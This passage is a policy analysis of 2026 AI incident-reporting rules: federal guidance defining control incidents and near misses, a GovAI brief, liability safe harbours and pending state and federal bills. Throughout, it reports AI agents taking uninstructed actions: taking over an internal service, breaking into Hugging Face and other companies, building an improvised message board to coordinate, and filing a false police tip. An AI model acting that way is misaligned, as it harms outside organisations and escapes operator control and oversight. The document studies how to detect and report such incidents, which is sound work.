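NIST, the NSA and CISA published the most detailed federal text, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the day after the task force's first formal meeting. NIST is the government's standards agency, and the NSA is an intelligence agency that also works on cybersecurity. The document sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

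The agencies define an SI control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by their operator. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The limits may be explicit or implicit, and may define the task or protect human oversight. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

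A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. These events may reveal weaknesses in the measures meant to prevent, detect or respond to incidents.

The definition covers the attack on Hugging Face and, most likely, the visa applications. It also covers the event of 5 July, when OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 differs because attackers were directing the model. The false tip to the Philadelphia police is harder to classify. Anthropic had told Claude to invent and carry out tasks on web pages, so whether the tip was "uninstructed" depends on how much that instruction permitted.

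The last three of the ten practices concern reporting:

1. Coordinate with affected parties.
2. Notify the government.
3. Share information publicly.

Hoefer writes that the guidance creates channels for sharing information with the three agencies about both incidents and near misses. It also calls for tamper-resistant logs, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report.

A compulsory rule with this definition could have made a practical difference in July. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the takeover of its internal service by 8 July, three days before its agents entered Hugging Face's live systems. Under California's 15-day deadline, it could have waited until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had removed the intruder. An early report would have given officials a chance to stop the attack, but somebody would still have had to understand the report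 and persuade OpenAI to pause its tests.

### Six choices, before and after July

Both the guidance and OpenAI's September reports set a much lower threshold than the state laws do. Early that month, OpenAI complained that there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment. Six weeks later, the agencies published a definition that distinguishes control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or information is the target.

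The match may be a coincidence. The agencies relate their definition to NIST's older definition of a cybersecurity incident, and their introduction names no AI company. NIST was already working on the subject before the attack, prompted by a 2025 federal directive. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a workshop held two months earlier, on 14 May, with more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

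The inclusion of near misses predates the summer. Wei and Heim included them in their definition of an incident in 2025, and none of the companies' early disclosures was a systematic account of near misses.

The scope of the guidance is better evidence of influence. The May workshop dealt with AI incidents in general, but the October document concentrates on training and evaluation, which is where OpenAI's agents and Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. The best-known disclosures of 2025 had concerned released products. SB 53 already covered internal use, so the idea of regulating what developers do internally is older than these cases. But the Hugging Face attack probably influenced the guidance, because a general programme of work produced a document about training and evaluation three months after the attack.

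No company's disclosure was a model for the task force's demand for immediate notice. Even OpenAI's September framework allows six business days or more for publication. The demand came so soon after Anthropic's October report that the report almost certainly prompted it, but as an example of what officials disliked. The idea of very fast notice is older. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommended notifying a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and SB 53 sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger.

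Two late disclosures support the case for the early notices that Wei and Heim recommend. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's tests, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

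The guidance on whom to notify resembles what Anthropic did in July, when it notified the victims it could reach before publishing. But security researchers have long told affected companies about a flaw before announcing it, so the agencies didn't need an AI precedent for that. The agencies also ask for a public account, which is more distinctive. No law in force or awaiting its start date makes a developer publish an incident, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both done so. The agencies don't credit either company, but they now expect something that developers had recently chosen to do voluntarily.

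The contents of the reports have a different origin. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts and the guidance all cover evidence, causes and fixes, but the agencies openly build on NIST's general cybersecurity framework and its guide to incident response, and the companies drew on the same tradition of writing post-mortems. One recommended precaution is a clearer sign of the disclosures' influence. The agencies advise developers to restrict communication between agents to intended channels, to prevent unauthorised coordination, and the drafters had probably read OpenAI's or METR's account of the agents' improvised message board.

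METR's review of OpenAI's agents may have made outside scrutiny seem more normal, but the rules call for a different kind. METR reconstructed a single event, whereas the White House accord asks for auditors, who check a company's controls at intervals, and California wants continuing independent oversight. Proposals for independent investigation predate the accord and California's announcement. In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended an independent agency for investigating AI incidents, and California's legislators introduced SB 813 and AB 1405 in 2025. Neither the accord nor California's announcement creates a body for investigating AI incidents with powers like those of the NTSB.

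### GovAI's seven recommendations

In a September policy brief, GovAI uses the Hugging Face attack to argue that reporting rules can miss important safety failures. It also criticizes the EU's rules for not requiring an independent outside investigation or making developers routinely share what they learn. The table lists each of the brief's seven recommendations with the closest measure that existed by early December.

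| Recommendation | Closest measure |
|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | The October guidance defines them, but reporting is voluntary |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The guidance covers all three; SB 53 covers internal use but has a high threshold |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | The EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI; the accord's auditors have a different job |
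| Require more reliable ways of tracing agents to whoever runs them | No requirement |
| Specify which data developers must keep | The guidance calls for preserved evidence and secure logs |
| Try out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports | Reported federal advice to limit liability for a year |
| Make developers plan their fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons | The guidance calls for after-action reports and stronger controls before a restart |

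Most of these measures are voluntary, so they do not resolve GovAI's main complaint. A developer that follows the October guidance will produce much of the evidence requested in the brief, but the guidance sets no penalty for ignoring it.

Tracing agents and keeping data have received less attention than near misses, but the summer's cases strongly support both. Hugging Face could not tell at first whose agent had attacked it, and Anthropic needed months-old transcripts to discover Claude's January break-in. If agents carry no reliable identification and developers delete their logs, incidents will often go unreported despite a duty to report, because nobody can establish what happened or who should report it.

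Safe harbours are harder to combine with the other recommendations, because a company that must submit to an independent investigation will expect regulators to read the findings. GovAI proposes only to pilot them, which is sensible, since nobody yet knows how much protection AI developers would need to report candidly.

### Objections and replies

Hoefer and McGregor both warn that a candid report could help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor build a case against the company. California's lawsuit against OpenAI supports their warning. The state sued on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, four months after OpenAI admitted its role. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe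 its products are.

Silence would probably not have protected OpenAI for long, and a company accused of misleading people about safety may be better off for having published its failures. But a lawyer could cite the case when advising the next company to admit the event and say as little as possible about the warnings its staff missed, even though such warnings were among the most useful parts of OpenAI's August report.

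The federal government may be trying to lower this risk. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force advised agencies in mid-November to limit regulatory liability for 12 months so that companies would report critical incidents voluntarily. The article is on a software company's news page and relies on an unnamed official, so its details need some caution. If it is right, the task force moved from threats to incentives within about five weeks. But the limit would not bind California's attorney general or private plaintiffs, and companies could still worry about what happens when the 12 months end.

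If every attempt to leave a test environment counted as a near miss, a small government office could receive more reports than it could read. The agencies partly address this by telling developers to set criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, though they list severity scores among the areas for future work. *Trust but Verify* includes how incident information is sorted among the early design choices that will affect California for years. Companies could report serious cases individually and minor ones as periodic totals, along with the number of test runs. The state laws currently have the opposite problem because they make too few events reportable.

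The more a report explains about a failure, the more it may help an attacker repeat it. Officials can manage much of this risk by asking for a full version for the government and a shorter one for the public. Security agencies already label documents by who may see them. The October guidance is labeled for unrestricted sharing, and a developer's report could carry a stricter label. But withholding details also prevents other developers and outside researchers from learning from them. Releasing those details on a set date, once the developer has fixed the weakness, would reduce this problem.

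Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train and test agents, but it does include coordination with affected parties, and the agencies ask developers to create channels through which outsiders can report an incident or supply information. Such a channel helps only if the victim knows which company to contact, and Hugging Face at first did not. Prompt notice is also voluntary under the guidance. The Australian case suggests that a named contact and a deadline for telling victims would be a modest but useful addition.

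SB 53 applies to models trained with a very large amount of computing power, and some of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Models trained with less computing power can also do harm. Anyone can download and run an open model, and its developer may have no record of what a copy did on somebody else's computer. A reporting duty that falls only on developers will miss those cases even if it covers models and companies of every size.

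The agencies suggest that their practices may also apply to organisations that deploy agents, and California proposes baseline standards for all AI developers. CSET would also let members of the public report incidents, which could catch harm that a model's developer never knew about or is no longer around to report. A brief notice giving the date, the model, the harm and the people affected would cost a small company little, which addresses the usual worry about extending duties to such companies. Officials could ask for a full analysis only in serious cases.

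### What was pending in December 2026

Members of Congress had introduced at least one bill to make AI companies report dangerous behaviour, including attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill" (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Unlike SB 53, such a law would apply even if nobody had been hurt. Senators were also considering a duty of care, under which the Commerce Department could demand evidence that a company was taking precautions.

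Those were the proposals in mid-September, and the reporting bill had not become law by the end of November. Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

California may act sooner. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. New York's and Illinois's laws, which take effect at about the same time, use the definition that California is considering expanding. The task force's 120 days end on 12 February.
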